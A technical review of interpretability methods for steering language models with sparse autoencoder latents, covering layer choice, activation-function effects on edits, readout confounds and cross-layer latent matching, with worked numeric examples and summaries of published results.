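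Having relevant text to continue from explains only about half of the improvement after the restart. With steering on, continuations scored 8.7 on average with no earlier text, 30.4 after a relevant passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own corrections. But this comparison favours the model's own corrections, because the researchers took them from 447 responses in which the later attempt had already scored higher than the first.

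#### Layer 33 or layer 50

The SAE for Llama 3.3 70B comes from layer 50 of 80, but McKenzie and colleagues added its directions at layer 33. They report that this gave better results and clearer examples of recovery. They hypothesize that an earlier edit leaves more layers (47 instead of 30) to process the disturbance and possibly correct it.

The plateau experiments make this hypothesis plausible, since GPT-2 Large damped perturbations more when they were made at early layers. The results for Gemma 2 27B also fit, since the researchers tested layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22 because it showed more recovery.

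In both models, however, they chose the layer after seeing the results, and they warn that this could bias their findings. If recovery rates vary by chance or for reasons unrelated to depth, choosing the layer with more recovery will make that layer look special. They chose layer 33 before the main ablation experiments, so this choice could bias the comparison between layers but not the comparison between the 26 latents and random ones. Moving a direction from layer 50 to layer 33 may also change how well it fits the activations there.

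There is also a reason to expect the opposite. When the model processes its own off-topic text, the layers before the edit receive the words but not the added direction. There are 33 such layers for an edit at layer 33 and 50 for an edit at layer 50. If recovery begins with detecting irrelevant words, as the test with the unsteered model suggests, a later edit would leave more layers that can detect them without interference.

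A fair test would add the same directions at several layers chosen in advance, and tune the strength at each layer so that first attempts score equally badly. Finding that recovery becomes rarer with depth would support the hypothesis. Until someone runs this test, a researcher who steers long answers at an early or middle layer should read them to the end, because an edit that controls the first paragraph may have stopped working by the third.

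## What TopK and JumpReLU do to an edit

Every edit passes through the model's own nonlinear steps: the attention weights, the MLP's activation function and normalisation. In later layers, these steps damp or magnify the edit. TopK and JumpReLU are part of the SAE instead, and in many steering experiments they never act on the edit.

A steered model can behave as though it had a threshold, which is easy to confuse with the threshold in JumpReLU. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on Qwen3 models and added one latent's decoder direction to the residual stream to make the models refuse requests. As the coefficient grew, refusals of unsafe requests rose, peaked at a coefficient of about 0.3 to 0.5 and then fell almost to zero. JumpReLU cannot explain this curve, because the steered run did not include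 the SAE.

The formula for a clamp, h' = h + (c − z_i) d_i, shows the same thing. The activation function helps to produce z_i, but it has finished its work before the edit. An SAE's activation function acts on an edit in only three cases:

- The researcher changes the pre-activations, so the edit comes before the activation function.
- A later SAE re-encodes the edited stream to measure what has changed.
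- A later SAE is part of the running model, and its reconstruction replaces the edited stream.

### Editing before the activation function

Suppose a TopK SAE with k = 2 has three latents with pre-activations of 5, 4 and 3.5. The table shows the code after two edits, made on either side of TopK:

| Edit | Code if the edit comes after TopK | Code if the edit comes before TopK |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 4, 0) | (5, 4, 0) |
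| Raise latent 3 by 1 | (5, 4, 1) | (5, 0, 4.5) |
| Set latent 1 to zero | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 3.5) |

An edit made after TopK changes only one latent. Raising latent 3 before TopK also turns off latent 2, and ablating latent 1 before TopK also turns on latent 3. A researcher who ablates latent 1 before TopK therefore removes its direction and adds latent 3's, and can't attribute the result to latent 1 alone.

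JumpReLU latents don't compete in this way, but each one's activation jumps from 0 to its threshold when the pre-activation crosses that threshold. With a threshold of 2 and a pre-activation of 1.5, adding 0.4 before JumpReLU leaves the latent at 0, while adding 0.6 turns it on at 2.1. Adding the same amounts after JumpReLU gives 0.4 and 0.6, which are smaller than any positive value the encoder can produce for this latent.

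*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives this jump by minimizing reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty λ for each value kept. Leaving out a value u adds u²/2 to the error, so keeping it gives a lower total only when u exceeds √(2λ). When λ is 2, the threshold is also 2. Leaving out 1.9 then adds about 1.8 to the error, which is less than the penalty, but leaving out 2.1 adds about 2.2. Replacing the penalty with a limit of k latents gives TopK.

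Researchers usually edit the latent activations after applying TopK or JumpReLU, so they avoid this problem. It can still arise by accident if someone adds a vector to the residual stream and then passes the result through an SAE at the same site.

The activation function also determines what an ablation removes. If the latent of interest is the one at 3.5, TopK sets it to zero, so ablating it does nothing. A JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 2 would keep it on, and ablating it would subtract 3.5 units. It also matters for edits that apply only where a latent is active. In one test, Zhu and colleagues clamp latents linked to hazardous biology to negative values whenever those latents are active. With TopK, a latent isn't clamped at tokens where stronger latents take all k places.

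### Measuring with a later SAE

Now suppose an edit at an earlier layer raises the third pre-activation of a later SAE from 3.5 to 4.5 and leaves the others unchanged. With k = 2, the code changes from (5, 4, 0) to (5, 0, 4.5). The third latent seems to have jumped from 0 to 4.5 and the second to have dropped from 4 to 0, although the second latent's pre-activation is still 4.

A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 2 can mislead in both directions:

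| Pre-activation before the edit | After the edit | Actual change | Change in the latent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 | none |
| 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 | from 0 to 2.1 |
| 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 | from 3.0 to 3.4 |

The change of 0.4 below the threshold does not show up, while the change of 0.2 across it appears more than ten times its real size. Changes well above the threshold show up accurately.

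With JumpReLU, a latent turns off only if its own pre-activation falls below its threshold. But one edit can shift many pre-activations, so several latents can cross their thresholds at once.

These errors affect only the researcher's reading of the run. The model never receives the measuring SAE's code, so that SAE's activation function does not affect the model's output.

### Splicing in a later SAE

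If the SAE's reconstruction replaces the stream, the misreading becomes a real change. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the three decoder directions be perpendicular, with length 1, and let each pre-activation equal the amount of that direction in the stream. The table shows what the next layer receives from the TopK SAE before and after the earlier edit:

| Passed to the next layer | Before the edit | After the edit | Length of the change |
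|---|---|---|---|
| The stream itself | (5, 4, 3.5) | (5, 4, 4.5) | 1 |
| Reconstruction only | (5, 4, 0) | (5, 0, 4.5) | 6.0 |
| Reconstruction plus the current error term | (5, 4, 3.5) | (5, 4, 4.5) | 1 |
| Reconstruction plus an error term saved from the unedited run | (5, 4, 3.5) | (5, 0, 8) | 6.0 |

Without the error term, a change of length 1 becomes one of length 6, and later blocks no longer receive a concept that the edit never touched. With the JumpReLU SAE, splicing erases the move from 1.5 to 1.9 and turns the move from 1.9 to 2.1, a change of 0.2, into a change of 2.1. Poduval and colleagues discarded the error term at every chosen layer in their in-sequence replacements, so some of the damage they measured may come from latents switching on and off in this way.

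Keeping the error term prevents this because it corrects whatever the reconstruction got wrong, but the researcher has to compute the term from the edited stream. An error term saved from the unedited run leaves the distortion in place, as the last row shows.

The protection also ends once the researcher edits a latent in the later SAE. Suppose latent 2 has a value of 4 before the earlier edit, so ablating it removes 4 units from the stream. After the earlier edit, TopK sets latent 2 to zero, so the same ablation removes nothing and the 4 units stay in the stream. Someone comparing the two runs might wrongly conclude that the model had compensated for the ablation.

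### When "TopK" means a fixed threshold

An SAE's name does not always show which activation rule an experiment used. BatchTopK SAEs choose their latents across a whole batch in training and then switch to a fixed threshold. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold so that k latents are active on average.

Suppose a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 is trained on a batch of two tokens, with pre-activations of (5, 4, 3.5) and (3, 1, 0.5). It keeps the four largest values in the batch, which are 5, 4, 3.5 and 3. If the 1 rises to 3.2, it replaces the 3. After training, the SAE uses a threshold instead. A threshold of 2 keeps the same four latents, but if the 1 rises to 3.2, the 3 also stays active. A trained BatchTopK SAE therefore behaves like JumpReLU, in that a latent's activation jumps from zero when it crosses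 the threshold, but it doesn't displace another latent as it would in TopK.

The public Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B were similarly trained with TopK and then converted to JumpReLU. Their developers had also modified the TopK rule to account for the length of each decoder direction. A latent with a value of 3 and a direction of length 2 can then outrank one with a value of 4 and a direction of length 1, because it contributes 6 units to the reconstruction instead of 4.

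Published labels for these SAEs differ. He and colleagues list Llama Scope under TopK, the activation function its developers used in training. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, lists the layer-4 residual SAE as JumpReLU, which is how it runs after training. So a result from a "TopK" SAE may involve no competition between latents, and the same may be true of the BatchTopK ablations by Cho, Wu and colleagues.

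Replacing TopK with a threshold has little effect on an SAE's reconstruction if the number of active latents stays about the same. Balagansky and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 64 active latents and ran each with both TopK and a threshold. The threshold lowered the TopK SAE's explained variance from 0.8577 to 0.8511 and raised the BatchTopK SAE's by 0.0013. Gao and colleagues found that a threshold worked as well as TopK when it activated fewer latents than the SAE had used in training, but worse when it activated more. They attribute this to TopK SAEs overfitting to the k they were trained with, and training on two values of k at once almost removed the difference.

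Conversion is also the cleanest way to isolate the effect of the activation function. The converted SAE has the same decoder directions, so adding a fixed multiple of a latent's direction gives identical results under both rules. Ablation differs only at tokens where just one of the rules turns the latent on. However, Gao et al. and Balagansky et al. used conversion to compare reconstructions and did not test edits.

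### Steering with five types of SAE

In the largest comparison of SAE types for steering, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of five types (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU), six sparsity levels (from about 50 to 820 active latents) and three models. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents and read the residual stream at a middle layer (12 in Gemma 2 2B, 17 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 20 in Gemma 2 9B).

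For each SAE, they steered with 100 randomly chosen latents by adding each latent's decoder direction, scaled to its usual strength. They tried six strengths on five instructions, then tested the best strength on five other instructions. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 2, as in AxBench.

They also tried to pick out the latents that steer well. On the prompt "From my experience," they amplified each latent tenfold and measured how much the log probability of the most likely next token changed. If that probability went from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, the change would be 0.59. They favoured latents with the largest changes in either direction and compared them with latents chosen by the output score of Arad and colleagues:

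| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Choosing latents by the change in probability at least doubled the average score in every model. No type of SAE was best throughout. BatchTopK had the largest and most consistent gains from selection, while TopK's gains were more mixed.

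The gains don't reliably show which type steers best, because Wang and colleagues express them as percentages of each SAE's own starting score. An SAE that goes from 0.1 to 0.3 gains 200%, but it still steers worse than one that goes from 0.2 to 0.4, a gain of 100%. They also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the best, which favours types whose scores vary more from latent to latent.

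The steered runs did not use TopK or JumpReLU, so these functions could affect steering only through the directions that the SAEs learned and the strengths derived from their latents. The selection step is a possible exception. Wang and colleagues describe it as multiplying the latent's value in the code by a factor, which would leave a latent at zero if it was off at that prompt. The activation function may therefore have helped determine which latents could qualify.

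The activation function alone also doesn't explain the differences between SAE types. The researchers set the number of active latents directly for TopK and BatchTopK, gave JumpReLU a target for that number, and penalized the size of the code for ReLU and Gated SAEs. They also steered with latents from each SAE's own dictionary, so some types may have been tested on easier concepts than others.

They mainly asked whether SAEs with more interpretable latents steer better. They scored interpretability by how well a language model's description of a latent predicted where the latent would be active. Across all pairs of SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time.

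The correlation was similar among TopK SAEs (0.39) and JumpReLU SAEs (0.42), but it varied much more with sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents and slightly negative among those with 520 or more. If a researcher uses interpretability to choose an SAE for steering, the number of active latents seems to matter more than the choice between TopK and JumpReLU.

### Allowing negative latents

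All five types allow only positive values. Zhu and colleagues argue that this splits a concept with two opposite ends, such as male and female, into two latents. Their AbsTopK SAE keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. With k = 2 and pre-activations of (5, −4.5, 4), TopK gives (5, 0, 4) and AbsTopK gives (5, −4.5, 0). In one of their examples, one latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

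Clamping an AbsTopK latent to a value of the opposite sign can therefore switch it to the opposite concept. For example, clamping a latent from −3 ("woman") to 3 ("man") adds 6d. An ordinary SAE with separate latents for d and −d would need two edits, ablating the "woman" latent from 3 and clamping the "man" latent to 3.

Zhu and colleagues clamped latents to make two models safer and measured the cost in general knowledge. They compared the SAEs with a difference-in-means vector (the average activation with a concept minus the average without it). Each cell gives the safety score on HarmBench, followed by accuracy on MMLU, both in percent:

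| Model and layer | Unsteered | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | 17.0, 77.3 | 79.1, 75.0 | 78.2, 75.2 | 81.3, 75.9 | 80.6, 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | 17.0, 77.3 | 78.5, 75.7 | 77.0, 75.0 | 79.0, 76.4 | 80.0, 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 19.0, 52.2 | 69.5, 48.8 | 69.8, 49.1 | 70.2, 51.3 | 70.8, 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | 19.0, 52.2 | 69.8, 48.2 | 70.2, 48.5 | 71.7, 51.0 | 72.0, 50.8 |

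AbsTopK had the best score of the three SAEs in all eight comparisons. Its clearest advantage was on MMLU in Gemma, where it lost about 1 percentage point and the other SAEs lost 3 to 4. TopK and JumpReLU were never more than 1.5 points apart, and each was ahead in some comparisons. The table has no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be noise.

AbsTopK also did well on ablation. It scored highest for all eight combinations of model and layer on both the spurious-correlation and targeted tests that Poduval and colleagues used. JumpReLU beat TopK every time on the spurious-correlation test, but only by 0.01 to 0.03. When Zhu and colleagues clamped the hazardous-biology latents, AbsTopK scored highest in six of the eight combinations.

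The comparison of AbsTopK with TopK is better controlled than the one with JumpReLU, because the AbsTopK and TopK SAEs had the same k, training data and number of steps. The JumpReLU SAEs followed settings from earlier work, so they may also differ in sparsity. Even with the same k, edits may still differ in size, and Zhu and colleagues describe the clamp only as setting a latent to a constant.

A simpler explanation for AbsTopK's advantage on MMLU could be that it usually reconstructs activations more accurately. Zhu and colleagues describe their clamps as controlling concepts in the reconstructed activation. If they passed on this reconstruction without adding back the error term, the MMLU scores include damage from replacing the activation, and that damage would usually be smaller for AbsTopK. Repeating the clamps with the error term restored would show how much of the advantage comes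 from allowing negative values in the edit itself.

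## Reading the effect from the output or from later latents

The effect a researcher finds from an edit can depend on where they look for it. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) steered Gemma 2 2B with a layer-12 latent that is active on a month's name when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". Encoding the stream straight after this edit should show a stronger month latent. But in the text the steered model generated, the latents that became more active were mostly for numbers and the digits of years.

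There are four common ways to read an effect:

| Readout | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities or text | the total effect on behaviour | which layers or concepts produced it |
| Re-encoding at the edited layer | how the added vector changes the SAE's code | any response by later blocks |
| Re-encoding at a later layer in the same pass | how the stream differs by then, latent by latent | whether any block used the vector, unless there are further controls |
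| Feeding the steered text through the unedited model | which concepts the edit put into the text | internal changes that never affected the words |

### Re-encoding at the edited layer

At the edited layer, a researcher can calculate an edit's effect on each latent's pre-activation from the SAE's weights alone, without running the model. Adding α units of a direction d_i changes the pre-activation of latent j by α w_j · d_i, where w_j is latent j's row of the encoder matrix. If w_j · d_i is 0.9 for latent i and 0.5 for a neighbour, adding 10 units raises their pre-activations by 9 and 5.

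Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, used this kind of calculation to design edits meant to make Llama 3.1 8B ask a chosen type of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. Morise measured how often each latent fired on text of the chosen type, then searched for a combination of decoder directions that should bring the model's firing rates closer to those. In four of seven cases, the best edits scored above 0.9 out of 1 for producing the intended type. This readout can therefore be good enough to design an edit, even though it doesn't predict how the rest of the model will respond.

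To study that response, Morise compared firing rates at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31 after an edit at layer 16. If a latent fires at rate p in one set of activations and q in another, the distance between them is

j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q),

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. Rates of 80% and 20% give 0.28 bits, and equal rates give 0. The total over all latents changed in a structured way at the later layers. Since the measure counts only whether a latent fires, it ignores changes in strength and inherits the threshold effects of the SAE's activation function.

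Morise also read layer 16 at the next token. If the edit acts at only one token, it can change this reading only through the word the model wrote, because the attention blocks up to layer 16 use activations from before the edit.

### Feeding the steered text back

Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of edits from generated text. For each of the 16,384 latents in their layer-12 SAE, they steered Gemma 2 2B and sampled 896 continuations of 32 tokens. They then ran this text through the model up to layer 12 without steering, encoded the activations with the SAE and averaged each latent's value. They defined an edit's effect on a latent as the latent's average on steered text minus its average on unsteered text. Because the second pass is unsteered, any difference must come from the words.

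Steering with the month latent most increased a latent with no clear meaning that is active on 45% of tokens (by 4.58). The next largest increases were in latents for the number two (1.38), a space before a number (1.31) and the last digit of a year (0.98). Steering with a latent for "say" raised a latent for "hello". Both steered latents act on what usually comes after the words they detect.

Adding a latent's own direction may therefore be a poor way to get its concept into the text. Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear map from a vector x to its effects, ŷ = xM + b. To raise latent j, they used

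s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖,

rescaled to length 1. M_j is the column of M for that latent, and the second term counteracts side effects that steering tends to produce whatever the vector. They call this SAE-targeted steering, or SAE-TS.

The test of SAE-TS covered nine topics. The score was a topic rating multiplied by a coherence rating, each between 0 and 1. At the best strength for each topic, SAE-TS averaged 0.36, compared with 0.22 for a difference between average activations and 0.13 for adding the relevant latent's direction. The gap between SAE-TS and the latent's direction was largest for London, at 0.54 versus less than 0.01.

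This readout misses an edit that changes the model's confidence without changing its choice of words. It also mixes the edit's immediate effect with later changes that follow from the model's own altered words. Because Chalnev and colleagues set each vector's strength so that the model's prediction loss rose by 0.5, some of the measured effects may reflect generally worse text. That could be why a latent with no clear meaning rose most.

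### Counting side effects at a later layer

Re-encoding at a later layer in the same pass needs no generated text, so it can measure a single prediction. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) used it to test whether researchers can tell in advance which latents will steer cleanly. Duan added one decoder direction, with a coefficient of 1, at the last token of 48-token passages, editing layer 12 and reading layer 16 in Gemma 2 2B, and editing layer 16 and reading layer 20 in Llama 3.1 8B. The study covered 300 latents in each of four models, using passages where the latent was strongly active, passages where it was weak or off, and random passages.

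Duan measured two things. Stability is the average of

|cos(Δℓ_i, Δℓ_mean)|,

where Δℓ_i is the change in all the logits in passage i and Δℓ_mean is the average change. A value of 1 means that the edit always moves the logits along the same line. A signed version, without the absolute value, also penalises changes in opposite directions.

The collateral measure counts how many latents in a fixed panel of frequently active later latents change by more than 0.05. Duan then divides this count by the average length of the logit change, which can hide damage. If two edits each disturb 40 latents but one changes the logits twice as much, that edit gets half the collateral score of the other.

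Neither measure separates wanted effects from unwanted ones. If the edited latent has a counterpart in the later panel, that counterpart's rise also counts as collateral.

#### Predicting the side effects

Duan tried to predict both measures from statistics that require no steering, such as how crowded a latent's decoder direction is, how often the latent is active, which other latents are active with it and how strongly its direction affects the logits. When activation strength was left out, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.40 to 0.59 for signed stability and 0.38 to 0.63 for the undivided collateral count. Gemma had the lowest correlation for both. Its absolute stability was essentially unpredictable, with a correlation of 0.03.

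In a second test, Duan ranked latents kept out of the fitting and compared those predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy, on new passages. Each group had 25 to 32 latents:

| Model | Blocks' layers left after the edit | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral per unit of logit change, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.879, 0.803 | 0.682, 0.707 (not significant) |
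| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 0.610, 0.538 | 3.486, 4.010 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 0.174, 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433, 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 0.220, 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209, 0.281 |

The predictions helped with both measures only in GPT-2. In Llama they reduced collateral by about a quarter, and in Gemma by only 4%.

Stability was also much higher where few layers remained after the edit. This may be because an edit's direct effect on the logits points in nearly the same direction in every passage, while later blocks respond differently to different text. The models and SAEs also differ, so the table isn't enough to confirm this.

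These edits were very small. In Gemma, the added vector had length 1, while the stream at layer 22 had length about 75. Latents that look clean at this strength may not stay clean at the strengths people use for steering. When Duan varied the coefficient in GPT-2, the clean group's advantage in collateral weakened at a coefficient of 2.

#### The first-order formula

Duan motivates the predictors with a formula for small edits. Let φ_j(h) be the value of later latent j as a function of the stream h at the edited layer. Adding αd_f changes it by about

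Δu_j ≈ α ∇φ_j(h)ᵀ d_f.

The gradient ∇φ_j(h) gives the later latent's sensitivity to a push in each direction, and its dot product with d_f gives the sensitivity along the edited latent's direction. If one unit of d_f raises the later latent by 0.3, two units should raise it by about 0.6. The formula fails if the push moves the later latent across its threshold or is large enough to change how the blocks respond.

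### The added vector is still in the stream

A later latent can change even if no block has used the edit, because a vector v added at layer 12 is still in the residual stream at layer 16. If the encoder row of a latent at layer 16 has a positive dot product with v, the latent rises.

Let r be the sum of all changes in what the blocks between the two layers write. The later stream then changes by v + r. The encoder is linear up to a constant, so latent j's pre-activation changes by exactly

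w_j · v + w_j · r.

The first term is the carried part, and the second is the blocks' response. Four made-up cases show why the latent's value alone cannot separate them. The latent is on throughout, so its value changes as much as its pre-activation:

| What happens between the layers | Carried part | Blocks' response | Change in the later latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blocks ignore the vector | 4 | 0 | 4 |
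| The blocks compute a new concept from it | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The blocks strengthen the concept | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| The blocks suppress the concept | 4 | −3 | 1 |

The reading is the same in the first two rows, but the model computed something only in the second. In the last row, the blocks have removed most of the added concept, but the latent still rises slightly, which could be mistaken for a weak positive response.

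Duan's gradient contains both parts. For an active latent, the formula becomes

Δu_j ≈ α w_j · d_f + α w_jᵀ J d_f,

where J describes how the output of the intervening blocks changes with the stream. The carried part may explain why decoder crowding was the best single predictor of collateral in GPT-2, with a rank correlation of 0.47. If a direction has many close neighbours at one layer, it may also overlap with many latents two layers later. They would then change without any response from the blocks.

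Ablation has the same problem, because the removed vector is missing from every later layer. When Laptev and colleagues removed a latent's predecessor from the previous residual stream, some of the drop in that latent's activation was automatic.

The definition of a connection between latents can also hide the problem. *CircuitSteer* (2026) draws an edge from a latent at one layer to a latent at the next if the first causally contributes to the second. A vector that the model merely carries forward meets this definition, because removing it changes the later latent.

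#### How much carries over in ordinary text

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) presents S2S, a method that trains the sparse code at each layer to predict the code at the next. Across eight models, S2S gave an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.587 for the next layer's pre-activations. A baseline that copied the stream forward unchanged still gave 0.323. Much of the apparent agreement between neighbouring layers therefore doesn't depend on learning how one layer's latents affect the next.

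Poduval and colleagues found the same kind of continuity over longer distances. Affine maps from earlier activations explained a large share of the variance in later ones, and in Gemma 2 9B that share fell with the distance between layers. A reading from a more distant layer is therefore likely to contain less carried-over material than one from the next layer, although the added vector stays in the stream unless a block cancels it.

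### Separating the carried part from a response

The most direct control is to subtract w_j · v from the change in the later pre-activation, which leaves the blocks' response. A researcher could instead subtract v from the later stream and encode the result, but the activation function might then switch latents on or off, so pre-activations are easier to interpret.

The affine maps of Poduval and colleagues suggest subtracting Av instead of v, where A is the map between the two layers and Av is the change it predicts in the later stream when v is added early. In one dimension, suppose v is 5, A is 0.9 and the later stream rises by 4.5. Subtracting v leaves −0.5, the amount the blocks removed, while subtracting Av leaves zero, because the map predicts the whole change. Subtracting v therefore measures the blocks' whole response to the edit, and subtracting Av measures only the part that a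 linear rule fitted to ordinary text does not predict. An edit may also point in a direction along which ordinary text rarely varies, which leaves little data for fitting the map there.

#### Random directions of equal length

Adding random vectors of the same length as the edit gives a baseline for the collateral count. If an edit disturbs 60 later latents and random vectors disturb 50 on average, most of the count is not specific to the edited latent.

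Random vectors do not control for the carried part, though. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 (1/√2304) with any given encoder row. A random vector of length 10 would change the projection onto that row by about 0.2, while a latent direction of the same length with a cosine of 0.7 would change it by 7. A stricter control would use a vector that has the same overlap with w_j as the real edit but is otherwise random. The carried part would then be equal for both, so any difference in latent j would come from the blocks.

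Comparisons between ablations should match the amount removed. Kaneko and colleagues ablated the most active latents of S2S in GPT-2 Large, then others of matched activation strength. Ablating the most active latents increased the output's KL divergence by 0.229, and ablating the others increased it by 0.151, although both disturbed a similar fraction of the activation (0.143 and 0.146). The amount removed therefore doesn't fully explain why ablating the most active latents had a larger effect.

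#### Latents at block outputs and later tokens

The input to a block-output SAE doesn't include the carried vector. If an edit at layer 12 turns on a latent in the layer-14 MLP output, that MLP has responded to the edit or to something the edit caused. If one block's output is unchanged, another block may still have responded, because there are eight attention and MLP blocks between the stream after layer 12 and the stream after layer 16. Gemma Scope has dictionaries for all eight, so researchers could run this check on Duan's edits.

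Another control is to edit only one token and read latents at later tokens, where any change must involve at least one attention block. This control is unavailable in Duan's experiment, which edited the last token, and in any experiment that adds the vector at every token.

### Finding the same concept at another layer

To check whether a concept survives to a later layer, researchers have to find its latent there. Each layer's SAE has its own latent numbering, so latent 500 at layer 12 has no special connection with latent 500 at layer 16.

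*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matched each latent in one layer to exactly one in another, choosing the pairs that minimised the total squared distance between their weights. Before matching, it multiplied each latent's decoder direction by its JumpReLU threshold and divided its encoder weights by the same threshold. This leaves the SAE's reconstruction unchanged but makes the comparison reflect the growth of the residual stream with depth.

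When a language model compared descriptions of matched latents from Gemma 2 2B, it rated almost none in the first layers as having the same meaning. Matches improved after layer 10. From that layer on, the similarity between a latent and its matches in later layers declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers.

Concepts may persist through the early layers even though the latents there match poorly. Balagansky and colleagues suspect that differences in sparsity cause the poor matches, since the SAEs they used had about 141 active latents per token at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. Choosing SAEs with more even sparsity made the matched latents better at approximating the next layer. One-to-one matching also gives every latent a partner, even if it has no counterpart or splits into two.

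#### Matching by weights and by activating text

In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) represent each latent by the tokens that activate it most. They look up the model's activations for both latents' tokens at the same layer, then calculate how far one latent's weighted set of activations would have to move to become the other's. Two latents match if this distance is small, even if their decoder directions differ.

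A language model judged whether 100 sampled pairs in each comparison had similar descriptions. These are the percentages it accepted:

| Model and site | Layers | Activating tokens | Decoder cosine | Decoder distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
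| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

Decoder cosine works almost as well as activating tokens for neighbouring residual layers, but much less well for neighbouring MLP outputs. This would make sense if residual directions are similar because the stream is carried from one layer to the next, although the two rows also come from different models and types of SAE.

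#### How a wrong match looks like disappearance

Suppose an edit raises a bridge latent at layer 12, and the concept survives intact to layer 16. The matching method picks a layer-16 latent for metal structures instead of the one for bridges. The metal latent doesn't change, so the researcher concludes that the layers in between removed the concept. If the method is right for 60% of latents, 40% of concepts could seem to disappear even if all of them survive.

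Chaining matches from layer to layer makes this worse. In GPT-2, matching by decoder cosine was 66.2% accurate from layer 5 to 6. If each of the six steps to layer 11 were as accurate and errors never cancelled, about 8% of the chains would be correct at every step. Cao and colleagues measured 7.8% accuracy for chained matches and 20.0% for direct ones. At least some of the apparent loss therefore comes from chaining, although many concepts may really have changed over those layers.

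A concept can also spread over several latents. Kaneko and colleagues followed a latent for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", from layer 14 to layer 17 of GPT-2 Large and found a clear successor at each step. However, a latent for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it. Anyone who tracked only the stronger of these two would have mistaken the split for a weakening of the concept.

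Cao and colleagues give a condition for trusting a match. If each estimated distance is within ε of its true value and the two smallest true distances differ by more than 2ε, the latent with the smallest estimated distance is certain to be the nearest. With errors of at most 0.05, true distances of 0.30 and 0.50 meet this condition, but 0.30 and 0.36 do not. The nearest latent by their distance may still be a poor match if the later dictionary has no latent for the concept.

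Before interpreting an edit, a researcher can check that the proposed match is usually active when the original latent is active on unedited text. Reporting the closest few matches also guards against mistaking a split or an error for suppression.

### When the output has no fixed direction

The output avoids the matching problem, but averaging it over prompts can hide an effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, in up to 64 contexts each. The vector they subtracted always had the same direction for a given latent. They compared the logits from the SAE's reconstruction with and without the latent, which keeps the reconstruction error from counting as part of the effect. (Both runs still lack the error term, so the effect could differ in the intact model.)

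Hoang and colleagues found that few latents moved the logits in a consistent direction. They tested latents chosen for facts about which country a city is in, across three types of SAE, and only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had a single output direction. Among latents involved in operations on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word, only 3 of 239 had one.

These latents can still matter a lot. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to trigger words and the model had to give the right label. On questions the model had answered correctly, ablating nine TopK latents together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other latents with similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6%.

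Hoang and colleagues suggest that this happens because a latent that helps with copying has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. If it raises the correct word's logit by 3 in each of 100 prompts with different answers, the average change in the logit for "apple" is 0.03. Researchers should therefore score each prompt's own answer. A later latent might show a shared step that the average logits hide, but researchers would need the same controls for the carried vector when measuring its change.

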